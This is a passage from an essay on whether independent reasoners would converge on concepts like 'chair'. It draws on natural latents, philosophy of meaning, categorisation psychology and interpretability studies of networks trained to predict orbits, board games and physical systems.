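Both results are approximate. If somebody raps on the seat, the whole chair rings, and the halves are no longer independent given a summary that leaves out the sound. As a screw works loose, the position of one leg becomes a poorer guide to the position of the seat, and when the leg falls off there are two objects, each with its own position. The conditions therefore also give a reasonable account of when a chair stops being one object.

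A chair has a position and a lasting shape for the same reasons a boulder does, and those reasons have nothing to do with sitting. A reasoner that finds natural latents in a single chair therefore gets the concept "rigid object of this shape" rather than "chair".

### Many chairs

Applying the same idea to the category of chairs requires different parts. Let *X₁* be 1,000 chairs picked at random, and *X₂* another 1,000. Suppose seats average 45 centimetres high and typically differ from that average by four centimetres. An estimate of the average from a single chair is then typically off by about four centimetres, but an estimate from 1,000 chairs is typically off by only about 0.13 centimetres. A large batch also gives a more precise estimate than a single chair of how many chairs have a back, how many have four legs and how much weight they usually hold. Someone who already knows these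 general facts learns almost nothing about the second batch from the first. The facts are therefore a natural latent over large batches of chairs, just as the bias is for the coin.

A world with only one chair has no such latent variable, because the chair has a position and a shape but no others of its kind to share features with. Three chairs are little better, just as three flips are too few to estimate a coin's bias well. The category is a fact about a population of chairs, so it appears only in a world that has many of them.

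Real chairs complicate this because office chairs tend to share features, such as castors and adjustable seats, that the general facts about chairs don't cover. A better model has levels, with one summary for office chairs, another for dining chairs, and "chair" as a summary of what the kinds have in common. But the two conditions also allow a summary for oak chairs, for oak chairs with three legs, and for every other group that is large enough. They therefore allow a very large number of concepts, and they don't determine which ones a mind with limited memory will choose.

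The definition also looks circular, because a reasoner needs to know which objects are chairs before it can summarise them. Programs that sort data into clusters face the same problem. They start with a guess about the groups, summarise each group, move every object to the group whose summary fits it best, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. This process may have several stable results, but usually not many. The reasoner still has to choose which features to compare. The choice matters less if many different sets of features give the same groups. Someone could pick out most dining chairs by their shape, by the wear on the seat or by the table next to them.

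### The alien AI among the chairs

The AI from Alpha Centauri developed in a world without chairs. The theorem is about two reasoners who make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner who has never encountered one of those parts. The AI's lack of the concept is therefore not evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

In the story, the first AI has wiped out the humans, but their furniture remains. If the visitor came to Earth, it would find many objects with a flat surface about 45 centimetres from the floor, usually with a back, and often next to a higher flat surface. If its memory were limited, it would have a good reason to summarise them as a group, even without having met a human or heard the word "chair". It might leave beanbags out of the group, and it would have little idea what the objects were for until it studied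 human skeletons.

The card game is harder to make sense of, because both AIs are supposed to have perfect, matching models of reality. Both models include every chair on Earth if "reality" includes the Earth, and neither includes any chairs if it covers only the laws of physics. The two AIs can still differ in which concepts they represent explicitly, depending on what each has had to use its model for.

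### Knee-high surfaces

A visitor that studied human skeletons could work out that people sat on chairs. It would then have identified what the psychologist James Gibson, in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), called an *affordance*, which is something an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords sitting if it is roughly horizontal, flat, rigid and about as high as the animal's knees.

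Knee height differs between people, so a stool may afford sitting to a child but not to an adult. The affordance still isn't a matter of opinion, since the stool would hold the child whether or not the child noticed it or wanted to sit down. Gibson thought affordances don't fit the usual division between objective and subjective, because they are facts about an object and a body together.

People with different bodies can share a concept if it is defined relative to their own bodies. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren showed short and tall men pictures of steps of various heights and asked which they could climb without using their hands. The tall men accepted higher steps, but both groups put the limit at about 88 per cent of their own leg length.

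The gas bags of Alpha Centauri cannot sit on anything. If their AI simulated human bodies to find which objects humans can sit on, it would agree with any other AI that did so correctly. But it would have no reason to single out this relation from countless others, such as which objects a cat could hide behind.

"Can be sat on" describes a seat rather than a chair, since it leaves out a doll's chair and a chair made of spun sugar for a banquet. People call these chairs because of their shape, their history or what somebody meant them to be. The concept therefore depends on purposes and customs as well as on which bodies can sit on what.

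### From energy to money

Concepts differ a great deal in how far they depend on the people who use them. The table gives a rough ranking.

| Concept | Depends on users' bodies | Depends on their purposes | Depends on their customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | No | No |
| Water | A little | A little | No |
| Tree | A little | Somewhat | A little |
| Chair | Heavily | Heavily | Somewhat |
| Money | Hardly | Heavily | Entirely |

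Energy is the strongest candidate for a concept that independent reasoners would share, because its conservation follows from the laws of physics. Only the unit people measure it in is a convention.

Water is another strong candidate for a concept that independent reasoners would share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) notes that many cultures independently formed the concept of a substance that people can drink and that flows, freezes and boils. But those cultures all consisted of humans, who need to drink water and live on a planet where it is often liquid. The critic's imagined octopuses in the methane lakes of Titan live at about −180°C, where water is a kind of rock, so they would have no reason to think of it as a drink. If they studied chemistry, though, they would find that the rock consists of one kind of molecule, and they could then predict that it melts.

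A small sample of an oak is enough to identify the species, because nearly every living cell contains the oak's genome. A splinter of an oak chair can also be identified as oak, but not as part of a chair. Being a chair depends on how large pieces fit together, so it meets the redundancy condition only if the parts are large. "Tree" is less natural than "oak", though it suits creatures who want timber or shade. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, so a mind that sorted plants by descent would have no group that contained all the trees and nothing else.

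Money depends entirely on the custom of the people who use it. Banknotes would stop being money if everyone stopped accepting them, but they would still be money if a visitor from space declined to think of them that way. The visitor would then be unable to explain why people hand over food in return for paper, even though almost any group of shoppers would show what counts as money. An observer who wants to predict people therefore has as good a reason to form the concept of money as they do, and the same is true of the concept of a chair.

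### Different cameras and different goals

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when reasoners converge on the same concepts, it is nearly always because the reasoners are similar. For example, if two systems have the same goals and surroundings, one with a colour camera may form the concept of blue while one with a black-and-white camera may not. Defenders of the hypothesis that independent reasoners converge would attribute this difference to the cameras, and the post accepts that this is fair. But they would have to make the same allowance for differences in environment, in memory and processing power, and in goals. If the hypothesis requires reasoners to be similar in all four respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

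The post illustrates the last two with a game on a six-by-six board of black or white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, this player can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares and play perfectly without any concept of a top half. If it has to use a short program, it will need that concept. Another player scores for white squares round the edge and black squares in the central block of 16. It needs the concepts "edge" and "centre" but not "top half", although it has the same board, senses and memory as the first player.

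In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a defender of the hypothesis conceded less than the post predicted, agreeing that systems need mostly the same environment to converge, but not the same senses. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, yet they acquired concepts of both as their abilities grew. The defender said goals can also differ, as long as they are varied and demanding enough to require general abilities, and that finding capable systems with different goals that don't converge would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis.

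The defender also described two alternatives to natural concepts. A reasoner can work at a lower level, which gives correct answers but may take exponentially more computation or data. Or it can use a concept that doesn't fit the world, which takes little of either but gives wrong answers. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural concepts, though a given reasoner may use only some of them. In the game, the instructions for separate squares are the lower-level alternative. They are manageable with 36 squares, but a board of 1,000 by 1,000 would need a million of them, while the rule about the top half would stay the same length.

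This reply works much better for some concepts, such as "wavelength", than for others, such as "blue". A system with a black-and-white camera could discover that light has different wavelengths by taking pictures through a set of filters. But it would have no reason to separate blue from green where people do, because that boundary depends on the human eye and on language.

The game is also a poor test of the hypothesis, since its squares start out in random colours. No part of the board carries any information about another part, so there is no natural latent to find, and the concepts have to come from the scoring. Once the game is over, an observer can tell which player was there from either column alone. For example, one player leaves the left-hand column half black and the other leaves it all white. "Which player was here" is then an exact natural latent over the two columns, and anyone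 who wants to understand the board has a use for both players' concepts. Another commenter made a similar point by putting both players on one board, where each has to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. Chairs are like the finished board in that human purposes put them in the world, but an observer with other purposes can still find them there.

### Objections from physics

Another criticism targets the claim about the world, starting with the defenders' favourite example, the gas. In classical physics, physicists calculate the entropy of a gas by counting the states its molecules could be in. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists first have to divide them into cells, and the laws do not fix the size of the cells. Temperature does not correspond to a single microscopic property either. In an ordinary gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules'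 motion, but the radiation inside an oven also has a temperature, and radiation has no molecules.

These objections are weaker than they seem. For a fixed number of molecules, choosing smaller cells adds the same amount to every entropy, so the differences between entropies don't change. The oven example supports the hypothesis, because the walls and the radiation between them reach the same temperature and one can work it out from either, as redundancy requires. A natural latent is defined by how parts of the world are related, whatever those parts are made of.

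The critics also argue that physics consists of theories for different scales, which don't merge smoothly into one another. The bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool are an example. The theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness there, and the theory that treats it as waves describes the pattern correctly, but physicists use rays to find where the waves pile up to form the lines. If each scale has its own concepts, there may be no single set for all minds to discover.

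That is a good objection to the idea that all minds will reach one complete picture of the world. It is less of a problem for natural latents, because the theorem is about two given parts of the world at a time, and reasoners who study the same patch could still agree about that patch. But Alice and Bob have to divide the world into the same *X₁* and *X₂*, and the theorem gives no reason why they should. People divide a room into pieces the size of hands and bodies and follow them for minutes or hours. A mind that could sense nothing larger than a molecule, or that needed 1,000 years to complete a thought, might never consider a piece of the world in which a chair shows up.

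### Concepts that fit the same evidence

Wentworth and Lorell present their theorem as a response to a problem they take from Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different contents. Quine's best-known example is a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "attached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't show which meaning is right, because all three are present whenever one of them is.

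A visitor who learned the word "chair" by watching people point might take it to mean "attached chair parts". Under the theorem on natural latents, these two concepts are equivalent because they carry the same information. Anyone who knows where there is a chair also knows where there are attached chair parts. Either concept is enough to predict whether someone who sits down will land on the floor, but the equivalence doesn't answer Quine's question of what the word refers to.

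The number of concepts that fit a few examples is still a puzzle. The board with 36 squares has 2³⁶ possible patterns, or about 69 billion, and any way of sorting them into two groups could be the meaning of a word. If a learner considered every sorting, each labelled pattern would rule out only half of the remaining candidates, and the learner would need to see all 69 billion. Yet children learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nearly all the work of finding possible meanings must happen before the child hears the word. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the shortlist comes from the world or from the human brain, which we could settle only by studying minds with different brains.

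The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more serious problem, because his odd concepts lead to different predictions. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) defines "grue" so that it applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but someone who expects the first emerald examined after that date to be grue expects it to be blue.

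One can do the same with chairs. A *chubble* is either a chair that somebody has examined before 2100 or a soap bubble that nobody has examined before then. Every chubble that people have sat on so far has held them, and extending this pattern would lead us to predict that soap bubbles formed in 2101 will hold people too.

Goodman argued that whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". The date in the definition of "chubble" therefore does not by itself show that "chubble" is more complicated than "chair". Solomonoff induction has a similar problem, because its measure of simplicity depends on the choice of universal computer, and some universal computers have a short instruction for chubbles. Goodman's own solution was to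 prefer words with a long record of use in successful predictions. This works well for people, but an alien with a different record would have no reason to prefer the same words.

The theorem about natural latents does not solve this problem, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If Bob expects soap bubbles to hold people, the theorem doesn't apply to him. If he uses the word "chubble" but makes the usual predictions, he must also be keeping track of the date, and Alice can translate what he says. The theorem guarantees agreement about concepts only among reasoners who already learn from experience in the same way.

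### How concepts split and merge

Even people who learn in the same way revise their concepts. Greek astronomers at first had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later realised that both were the planet now called Venus. Pluto counted as a planet until 2006. Hu proposes that such changes happen through concepts competing to describe new experience.

Let *I* be a reasoner's total experience, and suppose the reasoner divides it between two concepts, *P₁* and *P₂*. Hu requires that any one of the three can be worked out from the other two, so that nothing is lost. As before, *K* stands for description length. The cost of the division is its *excess information*,

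*K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)*,

which is the number of bits that the reasoner wastes by describing the two separately. The morning star and the evening star follow the same orbit. If that orbit takes 300 bits to describe, then a reasoner who treats them as two objects writes it down twice and wastes about 300 bits. Merging them saves those bits.

A new object, such as a high seat with a very low back, could be classed as either a chair or a stool. Apart from some correction terms, Hu's rule assigns it to whichever concept allows the shorter description. If it takes 1,100 bits to describe as an unusual chair and 900 as an unusual stool, it is classed as a stool, which slightly changes the stool concept used to classify later objects. Pluto's case looks similar. It was an unusual planet, very small and with a tilted orbit, but from 1992 astronomers found many other icy bodies beyond Neptune, and Pluto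 was ordinary among them.

Hu shows that a very simple version of this competition is a standard clustering method, in which each new data point joins the group with the nearest average. This method can produce different groups depending on where it starts and the order in which the data arrive, so two reasoners who saw the same furniture in different orders might draw the line between chairs and stools differently. They would probably still agree about the typical examples of each, which is enough for most conversations.

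The same framework measures how hard a concept is to teach. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn what counts as one from a few examples or a short description, which Hu calls *grounds*. Hu proves that the grounds for a division of experience can't be shorter in total than its excess information, so only a division with little excess information can be taught with a few examples. Few such divisions exist, because each extra bit of excess information allowed at most roughly doubles the number of possible divisions. This gives some support to the idea that reasoners have a limited set of concepts to choose from, at least if they share both their experience and their procedure for dividing it.

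Concepts are harder to teach to someone whose experience differs from the teacher's. Hu gives the example of explaining "horse" to a culture that has no horses. A one-line dictionary entry wouldn't be enough, so the teacher would have to describe the animal's anatomy and behaviour. Similarly, the first AI would have to explain human knees before it could explain chairs to the one from Alpha Centauri.

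Hu's account also has an odd consequence for a reasoner with unlimited computation. A division in which one concept contains all of experience and the other contains nothing wastes almost no bits, so by this measure it is about as good as any division can be. Hu answers that concepts stay separate only because computation is limited. In practice, "chair" remains a separate concept because it describes chairs more briefly than any description of the whole world that we have. With unlimited computation, "the whole world" might always give a description at least as short.

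## What people and trained networks show

People and trained neural networks have limited memory, data and time, so their concepts are evidence of what such limits produce. Psychologists have studied the concept of a chair directly. Most experiments on networks have studied other things, such as planets and board games, and their results apply to chairs only by analogy.

### Chairs, furniture and kitchen chairs

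One object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that people rely mainly on the middle level, which they named the *basic level*. Their argument rests on the fact that certain features often occur together. Things with feathers tend to have wings, and things that look like chairs are more likely to work as seats than things that look like cats. If every combination of features were equally common, one way of dividing things up would be as good as another.

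To measure how well a category captures these bundles, they used *cue validity*, the probability that something with a given feature belongs to the category. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of the features its members share. Suppose 80 per cent of things with a seat are chairs, and 70 per cent of things with a backrest are chairs. These two features give "chair" a score of 1.5. If a quarter of all chairs are kitchen chairs, the same features give "kitchen chair" only about 0.4. They add nothing to the score for "furniture", because tables and lamps have neither.

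In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of everyday things. Twenty students saw each of the 90 names, and the researchers kept an attribute if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In a second experiment, another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when they use each thing. The researchers counted a movement, such as bending the knees just before touching the seat, if at least four students put it at the same point in the same activity.

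| Level | Attributes in common | After the judges' corrections | Movements in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chair, table and lamp (average) | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Kitchen chair, desk lamp and similar (average) | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.3 |

Nearly all the gain comes in the step from "furniture" to "chair". Other experiments in the series found that the basic level is also the most general level at which things have similar outlines, and that children learn basic-level names first.

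The students might have been reporting what they knew about words. As a check, two people found 20 real examples of each of nine kinds of thing, including chairs, and described what they saw. Their lists included every attribute on the judges' lists. But the researchers had told them to look for chairs, so the check doesn't show that they would have grouped those objects without the word.

The basic level also depends on the learner. Rosch and colleagues had expected people to treat "maple", "trout" and "eagle" as basic, but the students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" that way. They left open whether a fish expert could list enough attributes of trout to move the basic level down from "fish" to "trout".

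Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, found that the basic level, which includes "chair", differs in kind from the levels above and below it. Knowledge of parts, such as the legs, seat and back of a chair, is especially prominent at that level. By contrast, people may define "furniture" almost completely by function, as Murphy (1991) pointed out. A reasoner that started from the arrangement of matter would therefore have more information for forming the concept "chair" than for forming "furniture".

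Even people who share a language disagree about where categories such as furniture end. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about bookends, and many gave a different answer in the second session.

### Sixty containers in three languages

If the way features cluster in the world determined people's concepts, speakers of different languages should draw the same boundaries between categories. *Knowing versus Naming* (Malt and colleagues, 1999) tested this by asking speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name pictures of 60 ordinary containers and then sort them by similarity.

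The English speakers' usual names divided the containers into seven groups, the largest being *jar* (19 objects), *bottle* (16) and *container* (15). The Spanish speakers used 15 names, and one of them, *frasco*, covered 28 objects. The Chinese speakers used five, and one covered 40. The Spanish speakers divided the English speakers' bottles among several names that also applied to other objects, so the groups were not simply coarser or finer versions of one another.

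When the same people sorted the containers by how alike they were, the three groups agreed much more closely. So people can perceive much the same similarities and still have words with different boundaries. Something similar happens with chairs. French speakers usually call an armchair a *fauteuil*, not a *chaise*.

This is evidence against the idea that independent reasoners would share the exact concept that English speakers call "chair". They might still recognise the same clusters of similar things but disagree about where to divide them. The experiment can't show how far even this weaker agreement extends beyond people, because all three groups had human hands and lived among factory-made containers.

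### Whether networks come to resemble one another

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the best-known claim of agreement between networks. A network's *representation* of a picture or sentence is the list of internal numbers it produces in response. The paper conjectures that pictures and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as the networks grow and their data and tasks become more varied. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

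Their main measure is the proportion of neighbours that two networks share. For a captioned photograph of a chair, a vision network's neighbours are the ten other photographs whose representations are most similar to that photograph's. A language model's neighbours are the ten other captions whose representations are most similar to that of the chair's caption. A neighbour is shared if the photograph is on one list and its caption is on the other. With about 1,000 captioned photographs, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance. The best pairs of vision and language models shared about 16 per cent, and more capable language models scored higher.

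That is clear evidence of some resemblance, but most of the neighbours still differed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging on and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

Part of the resemblance may come from how it is measured. If two networks each produce 1,000 random numbers for each of 1,000 pictures, a suitable weighting of one network's numbers will almost certainly reproduce the other's exactly. Larger networks produce more numbers, so they can look more alike for this reason alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, takes this work to imply that some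 of the reported agreement may be spurious correlation. It also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between networks, since the networks may share only a statistical model of whatever produced their data.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that networks' agreement about the relations among items remains after correcting for chance and generally increases as vision and language models grow. The agreement is much weaker under stricter measures that require distances to match. The networks, like the speakers of three languages, agree more on which things are alike than on the details.

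Few of these studies examine networks that predict how a world changes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions. A network trained only to match photographs to captions does little of the kind of prediction for which a reasoner might need the concept of a chair.

### Object concepts in language models

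While Huh and colleagues compared networks with one another, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) compared them with people. Du and colleagues gave models three objects at a time, such as a chair, a sofa and a banana, and asked which was the odd one out. One model worked from text and another from pictures. The study covered 1,854 objects, which form about a billion possible triplets, and collected 4.7 million answers.

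The researchers then summarised the answers by giving each object *i* a list of 66 numbers, *xᵢ*. The summary predicts that a model will pair objects *i* and *j*, and reject *k*, with probability

*exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]*,

where *xᵢ·xⱼ* is large if the two objects score highly on the same numbers. If the product is 3 for the chair and sofa and 0 for each of them with the banana, the model should reject the banana about 91 per cent of the time.

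The researchers did not set in advance what the 66 numbers should stand for, but people could interpret many of them as qualities such as being an animal or being food. The objects clustered much as they do in people's answers, and the numbers also matched patterns of activity in parts of the brain that respond to bodies, places and faces. So the models' answers contain a good deal of human conceptual structure. However, the study could not have discovered an entirely inhuman way of dividing up the world, because the researchers chose only objects that have names.

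Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a difference between models and people. They took more than 1,000 items from classic experiments, including *Natural categories*, and grouped them according to language models' representations of the words. They scored each way of grouping by

*information + β × spread*.

The information is how many bits an item's group gives about which item it is. The spread is how much the items within a group differ, and *β* sets how much the spread counts toward the score. A low score means the grouping is compact and loses little detail about the items.

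The models' groups matched human categories well above chance, but the models were poor at reflecting how typical each item is. People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. The models' groups scored lower than the human ones. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are useful in varied situations.

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the method that formed their groups is designed to reduce spread. But the conclusion fits how people use chairs. Someone who has to carry, sit on and buy chairs has reasons to remember differences that do little to shorten a description.

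### A network that predicts orbits

Language models learn from people, so it is hard to tell which concepts they would have formed on their own. Planets provide a simpler test because physicists know the laws that produce the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable parameters, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

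The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its star is

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They reasoned that if a learner already has the right concepts, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on them. So they trained the network further on the true forces for 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, and asked it for the rest.

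The network's answers were poor. In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best described the forces the network predicted in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample. None was close to Newton's law of gravity, and three left out distance. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

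Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks may learn instead. Researchers trained networks, including a transformer, on lists of moves, then trained them further on small sets of examples in which every board position had an arbitrary label. A network that has the concept of a board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels when the boards differ. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.70 on matching boards and 0.62 on different ones. A network with the same design but without the initial training on moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

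When the trained networks confused two boards, the boards tended to have the same legal next moves. This coarse-graining suits a network trained to predict the next move, but it isn't an error-free layer of abstraction, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later. A network that predicts a whole game therefore has to keep more information about the board.

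### Force or ellipse

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and attributed the earlier result to the test. Further training changes a network, so it can destroy what the researchers are trying to measure. They left the network unchanged and used a *linear probe*, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions and 0.05 for a network after full further training.

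They also found a likely cause in the further training, where every star had the same mass. The network could therefore do well on those examples without tracking everything that affects the force. Its internal record of speed and distance weakened, while its record of mass remained.

This makes it less certain that the original network lacked any trace of force, but a trace is weak evidence that the network predicts by calculating forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed why. They gave networks exact coordinates, where Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 strips and given each strip an arbitrary label. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's laws need only two, since for a short time step *Δ* the next position is approximately

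*r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) − GM Δ² r(t) / |r(t)|³*,

where *M* is the mass of the star and *r* is now the planet's position relative to it. But a network with a long record can also do what Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and fit an ellipse to the past positions.

| Past positions available | Variation in force that a probe explains | Variation in the ellipse that a probe explains | Prediction error |
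|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 per cent | about 90 per cent | higher |
| 100 | about 90 per cent | 99.8 per cent | lower |

A probe of the networks that seem to have fitted ellipses still explained about 90 per cent of the variation in force. The correlation of 0.91 found by Internò and colleagues corresponds to about 83 per cent, so their result could come from a network that fits ellipses. The two experiments used different data, so the comparison is rough.

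The table bears on the chair because networks with *more* memory settled on the ellipse, which is a higher-level concept than force. A few numbers describe an ellipse, and anyone who has them can predict the planet's position without calculating any forces. One reason the networks settled on the ellipse is that predictions from it are less sensitive to errors in the data. If each measured position has a typical error *σ*, then 2*r(t)* − *r(t−Δ)* has an error of about 2.2*σ*, while a curve through 100 positions averages much of the error away. The reductionist in the 2014 thread expected higher-level concepts to add error and more powerful reasoners to drop them, but here the higher-level concept reduced the error.

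If a second star passes by, the planet leaves its ellipse, but Newton's law still describes its motion. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the network that calculates forces would predict such unfamiliar cases correctly. So a network's success on familiar orbits doesn't show that it has a base-level model, and a network with a higher-level model may fail in new situations.

The latest follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an explicit higher-level concept can help a learner even when it isn't used for prediction. The researchers trained some networks to report a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. They ignored the angular momentum reports when testing the forecasts. Across five training runs, the average squared error in position was 0.14 with this extra task and 0.86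 without it, with distances measured in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

The results behind these averages varied widely between runs. When the researchers supplied velocities and masses to both kinds of network, the advantage shrank and appeared in only three of the five runs. The concept of angular momentum seems to have helped mainly by making up for information the network lacked, a need that comes from limited data.

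Christou and colleagues also repeated the test of learning force from a few examples. They measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own representation would change, averaged 0.54. These figures come from a single training run of each network, so the improvement may not be reliable.

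### What larger networks change

The reductionist and the critic disagreed about whether more powerful reasoners would have fewer layers of abstraction. Researchers could test this if they could count the concepts in small and large networks, but existing comparisons mostly measure something else.

Some of these studies show that size matters less than what a network learns to do. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested how well probes could recover the force pushing or pulling an object in a video. The probes did worse on video-generating models with up to 14 billion parameters than on an encoder with one billion. Shani and colleagues found that some small, older language models matched human categories better than much larger ones. Liu and colleagues examined how well a network learns which strips of space are neighbours. Giving it more than about eight numbers per strip made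 little difference, but using fewer strips or more data helped much more.

Concepts are also hard to count, because the number found depends on how long a list researchers ask for. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, made three lists of the recurring components in one language model's activity, with about one million, four million and 34 million entries. The longer lists often divided a component of a shorter one into several finer ones. Anyone who compares a small network with a large one has to separate this effect from a real difference between them.

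### Networks that learn from people

All the evidence that networks have object concepts like "chair" is confounded because people produced the data. A language model learns from text in which people have already divided the world into chairs, tables and stools. It could learn how the word "chair" is used without having any independent reason to group chairs together. Photographs also reflect human concepts, because photographers choose subjects that interest people and often keep a whole object in the frame. When a vision network and a language model represent chairs similarly, the similarity may come from the human concepts reflected in both sets of training data.

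The planet experiments use no human language, but they still rely on human concepts. Vafa and colleagues gave the network one pair of coordinates for each planet, so it never had to discover that the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms move together. The researchers had already grouped the atoms into objects, which is the coarse-graining that matters most for the question about chairs.

The tests have a similar bias. A probe can find the concept of force only if somebody decides to look for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. They only conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks learn. A network might divide furniture in some useful way that has no name, and a researcher who looked only for concepts with English names would miss it.

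The evidence shows that networks can learn human concepts from human data, and that networks with different designs learn similar concepts, but it doesn't show that a reasoner starting from physics would form the concept of a chair.

### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would simulate a small world in which thousands of particles stick together in lasting shapes, some of them with a flat surface and a back. Networks would learn to predict what happens next from the particles' positions alone, without words, labels or photographs. The positions would be listed in random order, so that the order doesn't reveal which particles belong together.

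The researchers would run two versions of this world, one with the shapes alone and one that adds simulated bodies that bend in the middle and rest on surfaces of the right height. If networks trained on either version form a concept of a rigid object, but only those trained with the bodies group together the things that bodies rest on, then the concept of a chair depends on having sitters to predict. The researchers could also vary memory, data and computation separately, and train networks of several designs to see whether they form the same concepts.

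To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers would need a decoder too simple to learn the same things itself, and an untrained network for comparison. They would also need to change the part of a network that seems to represent an object and check whether the network's predictions about that object change accordingly.

Internò and colleagues also studied networks that had learned only to predict the next state of simulated gas in space. A linear probe recovered the total internal energy with a correlation of 0.83 in a turbulent layer of gas and 0.91 in the outer layers of a giant star. In a simulated supernova, which the networks predicted badly, no probe of this kind did better than about 0.2. These results fit the idea that any good predictor of a gas has to keep the concept of energy in some form.

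But the energy of the turbulent gas is 1.5 times its pressure, added up over the whole region, and pressure was one of the network's inputs. Density and pressure are themselves averages over enormous numbers of molecules, so the simulation, though free of human language, began well above the level of particles.

Learning from video starts closer to raw observation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six video models on scenes in which an earthquake shakes a ceiling with an object hanging from it. The models were trained only to produce the right pictures. All six reproduced how the swing builds up when the shaking matches the object's natural rhythm. When the object started from a steep angle, five predicted its motion correctly after seeing two seconds of video, but only one could do so from a single frame. The others had apparently learned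 how the object moves but could not work out its state from one picture.

In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that networks can also get a higher-level quantity wrong while producing plausible motion. Each movement looked plausible, but the distribution of energy across the movements was wrong. A researcher who watched only a few examples would not notice the error.

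An earlier experiment comes closest to testing whether independent learners choose the same concepts. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, gave a program videos of moving systems and had it find the smallest set of numbers that would predict the next frames. For a double pendulum, which physicists describe with two angles and two speeds, the program estimated that it needed about 4.7 numbers, close to the correct four. When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but they were different ones. The different runs may have described the same states in different terms.
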